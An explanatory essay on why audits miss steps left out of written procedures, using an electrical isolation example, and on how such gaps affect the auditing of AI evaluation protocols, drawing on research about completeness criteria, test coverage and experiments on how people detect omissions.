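# Missing steps in safety procedures: why audits overlook them, and how to audit AI evaluation protocols

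## What a specification gap is and what audits check

A specification gap is a step or condition that a procedure needs to achieve its purpose but that its author never wrote down. People can follow a procedure with such a gap exactly and still be harmed, and an auditor who compares their work with the written steps will find nothing wrong. The problem is familiar in electrical maintenance and chemical plants, and it also matters for artificial intelligence because developers, governments and outside testers now judge AI models by tests that follow a written plan.

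An invented example shows how it happens. Before electricians repair a supply line they isolate it: they cut it off from every source of electricity, in such a way that nobody can switch it back on by accident. Suppose that a sound procedure for one plant has twelve steps:

1. Identify the line on the drawing and by its label.
2. Warn everyone who uses the line.
3. Switch off the equipment that the line feeds.
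4. Disconnect the line from every source of supply.
5. Discharge any stored charge.
6. Lock each disconnector in the off position.
7. Put the keys in the key safe.
8. Post a caution notice at each disconnector.
9. Test that the line is dead.
10. Earth the conductors.
11. Screen off neighbouring parts that are still live.
12. Sign the permit to work.

The engineer who types up the procedure leaves out step 9, so the electricians get a sheet with eleven steps. They carry out all eleven on every job for years. An auditor finds eleven signatures on each job sheet and correctly reports full compliance. Then a contractor adds a second feed to one of the lines, and nobody updates the drawing. The next crew locks off the feed shown on the drawing, signs for it, and reaches for the earthing leads while the second feed is still keeping the line live.

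The Health and Safety Executive's *Electricity at work* (2013), the British regulator's guidance on such work, calls the missing step "proving dead". The US rule reprinted in Northwestern University's isolation procedure requires a qualified person to check the circuit with test equipment before anyone may treat it as dead. According to the British regulator, most electrical accidents happen because people work near equipment that they think is dead but is live, or near equipment that they know is live without the training, tools or precautions for it. The regulator also warns against relying on a label before starting work, and advises applying earthing leads at the place of work only after the test. Without step 9, step 10 is itself dangerous, because earthing a live conductor causes a short circuit.

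A gap can also be within a step. The Health and Safety Executive adds that electricians should test the tester before and after they use it. A procedure that includes "test that the line is dead" but lacks this instruction has a smaller gap of the same sort, because a broken tester can make a live line appear dead.

### Terms

A procedure is a written sequence of steps for reaching a result safely. A specification is a document that states what people must do or build and is later used to check their work. The eleven-step sheet is both, which standard usage allows. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Specification*, a glossary entry from the 2015 vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives a procedure document as one example of a specification. The same vocabulary also defines "procedure" more loosely, to include unwritten routines, according to *Procedure*,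 a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST. Both definitions come from the 2015 edition. ISO published a new edition in 2026 that changed some definitions, according to BSI's *What is BS EN ISO 9000 Quality management*.

A missing line is a gap only if the procedure needs it to serve its purpose. The isolation sheet has no step for repainting the cabinet, but this is not a gap because paint does not protect anyone from a shock. A gap can also be a missing condition, such as a sentence restricting the sheet to lines with a single feed. A complete procedure can develop a gap even if its text stays the same. *Periodic Inspections*, a guidance page from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes two ways a procedure can become inadequate: an employer applies a general procedure to a job it does not fit, or someone changes the equipment without updating the procedure.

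An error of omission leaves something out, and an error of commission puts in something wrong. If the engineer had written "lock disconnector 4" for a line connected to disconnector 5, that would have been an error of commission, and a reader could have checked the instruction against the drawing. An omitted step leaves no instruction to check. People can also make both kinds of error while doing the work. An electrician who skips a written step makes an error of omission, but the specification has no gap.

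A conformance check compares what people did with what the specification requires. Engineers call this verification and distinguish it from validation, which tests whether following the specification achieves its purpose. *Product Verification*, a chapter of NASA's systems engineering handbook, bases verification on the approved list of requirements and validation on use by typical users under realistic conditions. To validate the eleven-step sheet, a crew would follow it on a practice line while somebody else measured the voltage. This would reveal the gap only if the practice line had a wrong label or a hidden second feed, because the eleven steps do make a well-documented line dead.

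In a specification review, the reviewer checks the document against its purpose, the hazards and the conditions of use, and asks what could still kill someone after the last step. In a presentation to a systems engineering symposium, Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) distinguish this from checking the product. They ask whether the requirements are correct, complete and representative of what the customer needs. For the product, they ask whether evidence shows that it satisfies the requirements and whether it serves the customer in real operation. Their table uses "verification" and "validation" for both sets of questions, so a company can truthfully report that it does verification even if nobody there has asked whether the requirements are complete.

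### What an auditor compares with what

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018) define an audit as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence "to determine the extent to which the audit criteria are fulfilled". An audit's findings therefore depend largely on its criteria. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), which replaced the 2018 edition in May, list as possible criteria not only requirements from a published standard, laws and regulations, but also policies and processes that the organisation wrote for itself.

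In the plant example, the choice of criterion decides the outcome. An auditor who uses the eleven-step sheet will pass the electricians, while one who compares the sheet with the US rule will see that the sheet has no test and will report it. The second audit can find only missing steps that the rule includes, because comparison with a document cannot reveal what that document lacks.

A verification audit consists mainly of conformance checks. The Health and Safety Executive describes one when it asks for monitoring, which it also calls an "audit", to ensure that workers follow the safety rules and fill in the permits accurately. OSHA goes further by requiring an inspector to establish, at least once a year, whether employees follow the steps, whether they know their responsibilities, and whether the procedure gives the necessary protection. Only the last question calls for a specification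 review. The employer must then produce a certificate that records the machine, the date, the employees and the inspector's name, but it need not include what the inspector concluded about protection. Anyone who later audits the certificates therefore learns little beyond the fact that an inspection took place.

All these bodies want the checker to be independent, but they mean different things by it. OSHA's inspector must be someone other than the people using the procedure. The British guidance prefers a manager who does not issue permits day to day. ISO distinguishes audits by the organisation itself, by its customers and by outside bodies. Each arrangement separates the checker from the work or from the organisation, but the checker can still be given the same eleven-step sheet. For missing steps, a stricter sense of independence matters, in which the people or methods doing the check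 do not share the author's sources, assumptions or interests. An electrician from another plant who writes down how to isolate the line before ever seeing the sheet comes close to this.

### Three failures that are easy to confuse

A step can be missing from the record of a job because the procedure's author never wrote it, the crew skipped it, or the crew did it but forgot to sign for it. Different checks find these three problems.

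| What happened | Audit of the records | Watching the work, sheet in hand | Specification review | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author never wrote the step | No sign of it | No sign of it | Can find it | Can find it, if the trial brings out the hazard |
| The crew skipped a written step | A blank, or a false signature | Finds it, if the crew works as usual | No sign of it | No sign of it, unless the trial crew skips the step too |
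| The crew did the step and did not record it | A blank | Shows that the crew did the step | No sign of it | No sign of it |

When a box on the job sheet is blank, an auditor who has only the records cannot tell whether the crew skipped the step, which is dangerous, or just failed to record it. Watching the crew usually settles the question. But if the procedure's author never wrote the step, the sheet has no box for it, and even a diligent auditor can check the records and watch the work without seeing any sign of a problem.

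Experienced staff sometimes fill a gap by habit, which makes it even harder to notice. ABS Group's *Missing Steps/Content/Situation Not Covered*, an entry in a scheme for classifying the causes of accidents, gives an example from a chemical plant. An operator failed to check the strength of the caustic in a neutraliser, and a release of chlorine followed. The procedure did not include this check, although most experienced operators did it anyway. Their habit makes up for the missing step while they are on shift, but the gap matters when someone follows the procedure exactly as written.

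### The AI evaluation protocol

An evaluation of an AI model is a set of tasks that testers give the model in order to measure something about it, and the evaluation protocol is the written plan for the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, counts as part of the protocol the choice of test items, the format of the prompts, the way testers query the model and the scoring. For an auditor to be able to judge the test as a whole, the plan needs rather more:

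- the claim, meaning what the test is supposed to establish about the model;
- the model version, with the provider that serves it, since two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities;
- the environment, that is, the computers, files and network connections within the model's reach;
- the prompts and tools, with settings such as how long the model may reason and whether the developer's safeguards are on;
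- the scoring, including who or what marks the answers (often another language model) and how many attempts count;
- the exclusions, meaning which items or runs the testers will drop and on what grounds;
- the decision rule, which links each possible result to a decision.

The Network's guidance covers much of this list but excludes the interpretation of results, so a tester who worked from it alone could finish a protocol that has no decision rule. It also leaves tests of agents (AI systems that use tools and act over many steps) mostly to other documents.

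Elicitation is testers' effort to get the best performance a model is capable of, for instance by rewording a prompt that the model misreads or giving it more time to reason. Without elicitation, a low score may reflect a bad prompt rather than limited ability.

An AI evaluation protocol can have a gap like the missing voltage test. A faulty set-up can degrade a model's performance in ways that average scores hardly reveal, so the International Network advises testers to compare a few early results with published scores. Suppose a protocol for testing a dangerous capability omits this comparison. The testers carry out every written step, the model scores low because of a fault in the software that runs it, and the report concludes that the model lacks the capability. An auditor who compares the logs with the protocol will find no discrepancy.

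Several parties usually contribute to such a plan. One group writes a benchmark, which is a published set of test questions, along with its marking scheme. A developer, an outside evaluator or a government institute then picks the benchmark, adds prompts and settings, and runs the test. Each party can therefore assume that another has taken care of a given step.

Shared guidance on AI evaluation is recent. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) invited comments until 31 March on a draft that the International Network's guidance builds on. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises the draft's three stages as defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST has also begun its own testing programme, which withholds the test data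 from models until they are tested, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Most of the people who act on an evaluation's results took no part in the evaluation. Businesses and governments use the results to decide whether and how to adopt a model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires, among other things, that evaluations be reproducible and externally valid, meaning that test results carry over to real use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count users, insurers, investors and policymakers among those who bear the consequences of AI systems but can scrutinise little of what developers do.

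Brundage and colleagues propose audits by third parties with access to non-public information, who would verify developers' safety claims and evaluate systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks start from a text that someone else wrote. Brundage and colleagues seem aware that this is a problem, since they want auditors to be able to define their own metrics and criteria, not merely confirm the ones a company has picked. An auditor with that freedom can do a specification review as well as a conformance check.

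### Kinds of evidence

Logical argument can show that a certain kind of check will never find a certain kind of gap, however careful the checker is, but it cannot show how common such gaps are.

Researchers can measure how well reviewers detect missing steps by removing a step from a complete document (a seeded omission) and counting how many readers, human or machine, notice. Because the researchers know what is missing, they can calculate a detection rate. They can also compare results from an open question ("Is anything missing?") with those from a presence check, a closed question about whether one named item is there. However, researchers can only remove steps that somebody has thought of, and a real gap may be a step that nobody has thought of.

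Error and audit records come from real work, sometimes in large numbers, but they include only the gaps that someone noticed and classified as gaps. A low count may mean good procedures or poor detection. Accident inquiries and reports of incidents during AI tests can trace in detail how reviewers overlooked a missing step and what happened as a result. They are written because something went wrong, so they reveal little about how often reviews catch gaps in time. Hindsight also makes the missing step look more obvious than it was.

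Surveys of published AI evaluations count how many reports include a particular item, such as the model version or the effort put into elicitation. These counts can show how much a reader could check. A report without the item is harder to interpret because, as with a blank on the electricians' job sheet, the reader can't tell whether the testers skipped the step or did it but didn't mention it.

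## Why checking against a document cannot show what the document lacks

Let N be the steps needed to do a job without anyone getting hurt, S the steps in the specification, and D the steps people perform. A conformance check looks for steps in S that are not in D (S minus D), so it cannot find the specification gap, which is the steps in N that are not in S (N minus S).

An auditor needs to know S and D to carry out the check, but not N. Suppose that crews at two plants both perform every step of the twelve-step isolation procedure. At the second plant, the disconnectors stand in a pit where gas collects, so the job there needs a thirteenth step, testing the air. S and D are the same at both plants, so both audits must give the same result, even though only the first crew is safe. The result is therefore no evidence of whether the procedure lacks a necessary step. A more careful audit wouldn't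 help, because it would only give the auditor a more accurate picture of D.

In the isolation example from the previous section, N has twelve steps and S has eleven. The crews perform all eleven, so S minus D is empty and conformance is 100%. N minus S contains one step, the test that the line is dead, so the crews perform 11 of the 12 needed steps, about 92%. The auditor can work out the 100% from the job sheets, but only someone who knows N can work out the 92%. Even 92% overstates how safe the work is, because earthing the line is dangerous without the test.

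Safety depends on N minus D, the needed steps that nobody performs. Audits can reduce the number of written steps that the crew skips, but they can also add to the needed steps that are neither written nor performed. Suppose one experienced electrician tests every line out of habit. D then contains a step that S lacks, and an auditor who records extra steps as well as missing ones will notice it. Asking the electrician why would reveal the gap in the procedure. But if the auditor writes the test up as a departure from the procedure and the electrician stops doing it, the job becomes more dangerous while the conformance figure stays at 100%.

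An auditor who used to be an electrician might well notice the missing test. But they would be using knowledge of N from outside the sheet, so they would be doing a specification review.

### Coverage figures

Programmers often judge their tests by coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that run at least once during testing. Google Testing Blog's *tott understanding your coverage data* (2008) gives an example of how full coverage can mislead. A function can return a fatal error, a recoverable error or success, but the code that calls it handles only the fatal error and treats everything else as success. Two tests, one with a fatal error and one with success, run every line, so coverage is 100%. A third test, with a recoverable error, would expose the bug, but it looks redundant because it doesn't increase coverage. Here, S is the existing code, and the missing error handling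 belongs to N minus S.

Such bugs are not rare. *Code Sophistication* (2022) cites Hemmati's finding that faults of omission, in which the program lacks a branch for some condition, are the largest category of errors that coverage criteria leave undetected. Even tests that follow every path through a program can miss them, partly because the surrounding code gives few clues that anything is missing.

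One response is to measure coverage against a different document. When a language model writes code from a prompt, testers can check whether the tests exercise each requirement in the prompt. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) uses a language model to match tests with requirements. In its worked example, the prompt contains three requirements. Two of the tests each run every statement of the code, so by the usual measure a third test is superfluous. Yet the third test is the one that detects the fault, and the only one that covers the third requirement. Measuring against the prompt is therefore an improvement, but it still misses any requirement the user never wrote down.

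Coverage can sometimes expose a gap in a specification when a second document differs from it. Under safety standards for car and aircraft software, testers must base their tests on the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests run. *Assisted Coverage Closure* (2015) lists possible reasons why some code never runs: the testers may have forgotten a case, the code may be unreachable, or the requirements may be too vague to describe a feature completely. In the last case, the programmer has built something that the requirements do not properly describe, and the tester can find it by examining the code that did not run. If the programmer and whoever wrote the requirements both forgot a case, there is no code for it, so measuring coverage cannot reveal the gap.

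*Covered Is Not Checked* (2026) points out that coverage also has a weakness when the code exists. Coverage shows only that the code ran, and a test can run a line without checking whether the line produced the right result.

### How many trials it takes to find a gap

Validation can find a gap only if a trial exposes the hazard. Let q be the share of realistic trials in which the missing step matters. If trials are independent, the probability that none of n trials reveals the gap is (1 − q)ⁿ.

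Suppose one line in a hundred has a second feed that the drawing doesn't show, and a crew tries the eleven-step sheet on 50 randomly chosen lines while someone else measures the voltage. The chance that all 50 trials go well is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%, so the plant would more likely than not approve the sheet. For a 95% chance of finding at least one live line, the crew needs at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 trials, which is just over 298 and rounds up to 299.

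| Share of trials in which the missing step matters (q) | Chance that 50 trials all miss it | Trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |
| 0 | 100% | No number is enough |

For small q, the number of trials needed is roughly 3 divided by q. Fifty clean trials rule out, with 95% confidence, only values of q above about 5.8%. If q is 1%, a plant that isolates 500 lines a year should expect about five of them to still be live, yet 50 validation trials could easily all be clean.

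These figures are optimistic because they assume that the observer notices the problem every time it occurs. If the observer misses half of the cases, the number of trials needed rises from 299 to 598. The figures also assume that each trial is an independent sample, but fifty repetitions on one practice line provide evidence only about that line.

The case in the bottom row of the table can arise in ordinary practice. Suppose the engineer builds a practice rig with exactly the feeds shown on the plant drawing. No trial on that rig can involve a hidden feed, so q is zero and a thousand successful trials provide no more evidence about the gap than one. Jahanian (2025) describes the same problem with the automatic shutdown systems of process plants in *What was Said, What was not Said*. If the safety specification lacks a necessary requirement, the designers do not provide for it, and the people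 who verify and validate the system do not examine it. Engineers who write test cases by hand typically limit them to what the specification requires.

Jahanian thinks that specification writers are especially likely to leave out "negative" requirements, which state what must never happen. For example, no reset command should energise the trip relay while a pump is in emergency shutdown. Writers tend to assume that the supplier knows such things from experience. To find these missing requirements, Jahanian recommends analysing the control program itself for ways it could fail or running automatically generated test cases. In Jahanian's experience, both methods have uncovered failures that the specification did not cover. They can raise q in the formula above zero because their trials do not come from the document under test.

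A tester who suspects hidden feeds can also raise q on purpose by wiring one into the practice line, and then a single trial is enough. But someone who has already thought of hidden feeds could add the missing step without running a trial.

### Silence, and questions that expose it

The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer calls this kind of defect "silence", which means that the problem has a feature that nothing in the text covers. Silence is one of the "seven sins of the specifier", a list of common faults in written requirements from an early paper that Meyer (2018) looks back on in *The Formal Picnic approach to requirements*. Naumchev (2019) defines all seven in *Object-oriented requirements*. The other six, which include contradiction, ambiguity and noise (irrelevant text), are all present in the text, so a reviewer can underline the offending words. To find a silence, the reviewer has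 to know something about the problem as well as the text.

Sometimes the text hints at what is missing. Naumchev treated an encyclopedia article on the 24-hour clock as a specification. The article allows times with or without seconds, but none of its later rules mentions seconds, so the writer settled on hours and minutes without saying so. Naumchev also turned one of the rules, that the day runs from midnight to midnight, into a program that could test a clock. The test crashed because it had to start at 24:00 and a new clock starts at 00:00. The crash revealed an unwritten requirement that the clock must be able to reach 24:00.

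Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues (1991), in *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems*, made the search more systematic. They describe control software as an abstract machine that moves between states, and set out criteria for finding errors in its requirements. The original set had 26 criteria, according to Leveson (2000), in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems*, and later grew to nearly 60. Three rules give the flavour:

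- In every state, the specification must define a response to every possible input.
- The conditions for leaving a state must together cover all cases, so that at least one of them is always true.
- Every state must have a defined response if no input arrives within a given time.

If a requirement applies when a reading is above 5, the specification also needs a requirement for readings of 5 or below, and one for no reading at all. *Completeness, robustness, and safety in real-time software requirements specification* (Jaffe and Leveson, 1989), an earlier report on the same approach, discusses this example and connects the criteria with accidents. In one accident, a steel plant restarted a furnace after repairs. The power supply of a digital thermometer had burned out, so the thermometer kept reading zero and the controller set the power to full. The furnace should have reached its operating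 temperature within an hour, but the computer failed to detect that the reading was not rising, and after four hours the furnace had burned itself out. The corresponding criterion is that whenever an action should produce a detectable change, the specification must state what to do if the change does not occur.

That criterion is enough to find the gap in the isolation sheet. Opening the disconnectors should remove the voltage, but the eleven steps include no instructions for what to do if voltage remains, and no way for the electricians to detect it. A reviewer who applies the criterion will therefore ask for a voltage test without ever having seen the twelve-step version.

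Other gaps are harder to find this way. If the sheet had lacked step 11, screening off neighbouring live parts, and had never mentioned neighbouring parts, none of its other steps would have prompted a reviewer to ask about them. Jaffe and Leveson distinguish internal completeness, which a reviewer can judge from the specification itself, from external completeness, which depends on what the system is for. In their example, an autopilot may or may not be meant to control the throttle, and nobody can tell from the other requirements whether a throttle requirement is missing. They conclude that examining the software requirements alone cannot guarantee finding every missing output.

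A specification can even satisfy the second rule by being vague. "If the line is dead, start work; otherwise, do not" covers every case but is useless as a procedure. Jaffe and Leveson point out that as few as two requirements can be logically complete, and that the test becomes more demanding as writers state more of their assumptions. If the sheet included the sentence "this line has one feed", a reader would be prompted to ask what to do if it has two.

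Engineers have used the criteria as checklists for projects including radar systems and the Japanese module of the space station. Leveson reports that they found the criteria very useful but hard to apply in that form. Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues' *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems* credits Lutz with a plain-English version that reduces the criteria to 16 questions. One is whether the specification gives a response to an input that arrives when it shouldn't.

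### Complete relative to what?

One objection is that requiring complete procedures is asking for the impossible, because nobody ever knows all of N and so nobody can show that N minus S is empty. The objection is right about absolute completeness. Leveson calls it "probably unattainable" for most specifications, since the only complete specification of a thing would be the thing itself. Ladkin and Sieker (2014), in *Notes on Properties Needed in Software Safety Requirements*, note that most people consider it all but impossible because it would require perfect foresight.

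It does not follow that reviewers can check nothing. Ladkin and Sieker propose relative completeness: the reviewer states a set of criteria explicitly and then checks the specification against all of them. Leveson likewise argues that a specification for a safety-critical system needs only to be sufficiently complete, which engineers can judge against constraints that come from a hazard analysis. For the isolation job, such a check might look like this, with the steps numbered as in the full procedure:

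| Hazard | Steps on the eleven-step sheet that deal with it |
|---|---|
| A known supply still feeds the line | 4 |
| The line holds a stored charge | 5 |
| Someone switches the line back on | 6, 7, 8 |
| An unknown supply feeds the line, or a label is wrong | None |
| The line becomes live again during the work | 10 |
| Neighbouring parts are live | 11 |

The list is finite, so a reviewer can finish the check and a second reviewer can repeat it. The fourth row shows that the sheet omits unknown supplies. If the list had also omitted them, the sheet would have passed, and the plant could have truthfully called it complete relative to the list. The check cannot reveal a needed step that is missing from both the list and the sheet, such as the air test in the pit.

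The table's second weakness is that it shows whether a step exists for each hazard, but not whether the step is good enough. Adding "test that the line is dead" to the sheet fills the fourth row, even if nobody has written that the crew must first check that the tester works.

Checking a procedure against a hazard list therefore cannot show which hazards the list lacks. Ladkin and Sieker acknowledge that the choice of criteria is "just that: a choice", and that their case for deriving software safety requirements from an early hazard analysis assumes that the analysis is complete. In *Ontological Analysis*, Ladkin (2005) asks whether you have thought of everything and, if so, how you know.

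The move is still worthwhile, because a hazard list can have its own checkable basis. In a mailing-list discussion, *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, Ladkin recommends listing all the objects in a system, with their properties and the relations between them, and then working out every hazard that this vocabulary can express. For the isolation job, the vocabulary would include lines, supplies and the relation "feeds". An analyst using it would have to consider a line with more supplies than the drawing shows, but could not express the hazard of gas in the pit unless the vocabulary also included air. Ladkin therefore also recommends asking which phenomena the criterion does not cover and trying to describe them.

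Drew Rae, whom Ladkin (2016) quotes, adds that analysts can settle this internal kind of completeness only if they can build a complete causal model of the system and keep it accurate. The contractor who added a second feed without updating the drawing left the drawing inaccurate, so any later completeness check based on it was out of date.

A claim of completeness is therefore useful only with the list used to check it, the list's date and its known limits. Taylor similarly says in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, a report from the Danish laboratory Risø, that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which remain uninvestigated. But Ladkin and Sieker found that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, did not require anyone to check safety requirements for relative completeness, and they recommended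 that the next edition require this.

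## Experiments on people looking for omissions

A completeness check works only if somebody notices that a list is too short. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice such omissions, using a diagram of reasons a car might not start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment again, with its instructions and figures.

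A fault tree starts from a failure and branches into the things that could cause it, grouped by type. Engineers draw them to estimate risks that are too new to have a track record, such as a leak from buried nuclear waste. Deciding which branches to draw takes judgement.

### The car that will not start

The full tree had six main branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. Most of them split further into specific causes, such as corroded terminals or lights left on overnight. A seventh branch had the label "all other problems".

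Ninety-three students saw this full tree. Another 29 saw a pruned version without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Apart from the number of branches, all of them read the same instructions, which asked them to think of problems that delay a trip by at least a minute and then estimate how many out of every 100 such delays come from each branch. The instructions warned that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities" and that the rest belonged under "all other problems".

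Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of delays under "all other problems" and 39.0% under the starting, ignition and mischief branches combined. Students whose tree left out those three branches would have put 46.8% under "all other problems" if they had fully allowed for what was missing, but they put 14.0% there. With the other pruned tree, the figure should have been 61.1%, but it was 22.7%.

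A reader who had no idea that anything was missing would keep the remaining branches in their old proportions and scale them up until they added to 100%. For the tree without starting, ignition and mischief, this gives 43.2% for the battery and 12.8% for "all other problems". The students' averages were 43.2% and 14.0%, so they answered almost as if nothing were missing.

| Readers | Branches removed | "Other" if readers ignore the removal | "Other" as they judged it | "Other" if they allow for the removal |
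|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics in the last row had about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen of them judged the full tree and 16 the pruned one. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the deletions as laypeople. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics' estimates for the pruned tree were about a third of the way from ignoring the deletions to allowing for them fully, while the students' estimates for the same tree were about 4% of the way. The estimate is rough because the groups were so small. Still, the mechanics failed to account for most of what was missing from a one-page diagram.

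A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged a car less likely to fail to start for any reason. If the same happens with a plant's hazard list, omitting a hazard leaves it unexamined and also makes the whole job look safer.

The experiment shows that judgements depend on what the diagram includes, because groups judging the same cars gave answers that cannot all be right. But the pruned groups may not have been wrong by the full amount in the table. Nobody counted real breakdowns, so the table only compares their answers with those of students who saw the full tree. Those students may have overrated "mischief" because they saw it in print, in which case some of the error is theirs.

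The participants also had a different task from a reviewer's, since they estimated shares and nobody asked them to name a missing branch. Someone who is looking for omissions may do better than someone who is only free to allow for them in an estimate.

### Why people underrate what a list leaves out

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) set out to separate three explanations: availability, ambiguity and credibility. They varied the credibility of the tree's cover story and separately observed people generating causes of the fault.

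The availability explanation is that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. "Ignition system" brings examples to mind, but "all other problems" brings hardly any. The ambiguity explanation is that the borders between branches are unclear. A reader who sees no branch for the starter may think of a dead starter motor and file it under "battery". The credibility explanation is that readers assume whoever drew the tree would have included anything important.

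It matters in practice which of these explanations applies. A reader who counted the starter motor under "battery" has at least thought of it. Other readers may miss it because it never occurred to them, or because they trust the author and have stopped looking for omissions.

In the 1978 figures, the ignition system's share rose from 14.4% to 34.3% when the battery, fuel and engine branches were removed, while mischief rose only from 5.1% to 7.3%. That looks like misfiling, since a flat battery is more like an ignition fault than like vandalism. On the other pruned tree, the named branches all grew in nearly the same proportion, which misfiling alone would be unlikely to produce.

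In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, Ofir (2000) found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but neither group adjusted completely. The mechanics' figures fit this finding well.

Ofir's second experiment suggests that asking readers to think of further causes before they judge the list can backfire as a remedy. People who generated only a few reasons for the failure gave a larger share to "all other problems" than people who generated more. Generating many reasons felt harder, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare. Two further experiments traced the effect to people with relatively little knowledge, who relied on how easily reasons came to mind, while people who knew more relied on the reasons themselves.

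Suppose a plant asks a new safety officer to think of ten more ways the isolation job could go wrong. The officer finds six, struggles to find a seventh, and concludes that the procedure must be nearly complete. That conclusion is unreliable, but an electrician can check each of the six hazards on the officer's list against the procedure sheet. The exercise is therefore more useful for finding hazards than for judging whether the procedure is complete.

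A reviewer's confidence that a procedure is complete is poor evidence that it is. In another experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people chose the more frequent of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. Experts have done no better on some technical questions. Seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail, and each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges contained it. Neither study was about missing steps, but signing off a procedure as complete is a similar kind of judgement, and usually nobody checks afterwards whether it was right.

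### Inspections with planted omissions

Software engineers have tested more directly how well people find omissions, by planting defects in requirements and asking inspectors to look for them. *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2020) reports three such trials with 56 computer science students in Rio de Janeiro. The students had up to an hour to review the security requirements for two "user stories", short statements of what a user wants from a piece of software. The material contained 14 planted defects: four omissions, four ambiguities, four inconsistencies and two incorrect facts.

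In one story, a customer wants to export personal information for use in other systems. Two of the five security requirements that follow conflict, because one calls for a particular encryption algorithm for credentials and another calls for a different algorithm for all data. A careful reader can find that conflict by comparing the two lines. But none of the five requires an encrypted connection when sensitive data leaves the system or requires each session to belong to one person, and these omissions don't make any of the listed requirements wrong.

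The inspectors worked with one of three kinds of help:

- the full list of high-level security requirements from the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes a widely used industry standard;
- the same list plus a reading method with questions for particular roles, including that of an attacker looking for weaknesses;
- Villamizar and colleagues' own method, in which software picks out the OWASP items that matter for the story in hand.

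For the export story, the software detects the word "export", links it with confidentiality, and produces five items. The inspector gets a form with a box beside each item to mark it as omitted. The table gives the average share of planted defects that inspectors found.

| Type of defect | OWASP list alone | List plus role-based reading | Items selected for each story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 23% | 32% | 92% |
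| Ambiguity | 26% | 30% | 45% |
| Inconsistency | 37% | 55% | 61% |
| Incorrect fact | 15% | 32% | 43% |
| All defects | 23% | 40% | 60% |

The published 92.4% for omissions is probably somewhat too high. Villamizar and colleagues also print each student's results, which after the same exclusions show 97 of 112 possible omissions found, or 87%. The third trial is the fairest comparison because the researchers trained both groups in their methods. The individual results from that trial show that students found 75% of the omissions with the selected items and 32% with role-based reading. The advantage of the selected items is large by any of these counts.

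The students who had only the OWASP list did badly, even though the list included the missing requirements. Of the 13 whose results counted, seven found none of the four omissions. The students who did well had a few relevant items and had to decide whether the specification covered each one. This method, a presence check, replaces a search for something absent with a few small comparisons.

In the third trial, students with the selected items reported an average of 1.7 defects that were not real, compared with 5.4 for students using role-based reading. This is evidence against the worry that a form full of boxes encourages people to tick them.

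However, the planted omissions were OWASP items missing from the specification, and the winning method checks for OWASP items. The trial therefore measured how well a presence check finds the kinds of gaps its list covers. Like the hazard table for the isolation job, the form could not have revealed a protection missing from both the list and the specification, or one that the software failed to link to the story.

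The table is also evidence that omissions are not always the hardest defects to find. With the list alone, students found omissions about as often as ambiguities and more often than incorrect facts. Villamizar and colleagues suggest that finding incorrect facts requires additional knowledge of the subject. Inconsistencies were the easiest to find for both groups without selected items, perhaps because both contradictory statements are on the page.

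Defects are probably harder to detect in real reviews than in this exercise. The students knew they were looking for defects, and the two short stories contained 14. A reviewer of a long manual may read for hours without finding anything, and must first work out where a missing step should have been. However, most of the students had little experience of security or inspections, and a specialist might not have needed a list.

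### A manual check that disappeared

People who haven't been asked to review a specification may also notice its flaws. A tester, for example, may find that a requirement is missing or wrong while writing tests from it. In *Does Quality of Requirements Specifications matter?*, Mund, Femmer and colleagues (2017) measured how often this happens.

Forty-one students at the Technical University of Munich had 45 minutes to write tests for three use cases, descriptions of how people use the system, taken from a company's 21-page specification. About half received a version of one use case with two planted errors. The obvious error was that the system would show an error message if the imported data was complete and valid. The less obvious one was that a plausibility algorithm checked the records and activation followed, whereas in the correct text a case handler had to approve the records and explicitly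 activate them.

The quiet error removed a mandatory human approval from the specification and left a sentence that read perfectly well. It is not a pure omission, because an automatic check replaced the approval.

Four fifths of the students noticed the blatant error, and 47% wrote a test for the correct behaviour. Nobody noticed the missing approval. Every student with the altered text wrote a test that accepted the automatic check, while every student with the correct text tested for the human approval. An auditor who compared either group's tests with the specification that group was given would have found that they matched.

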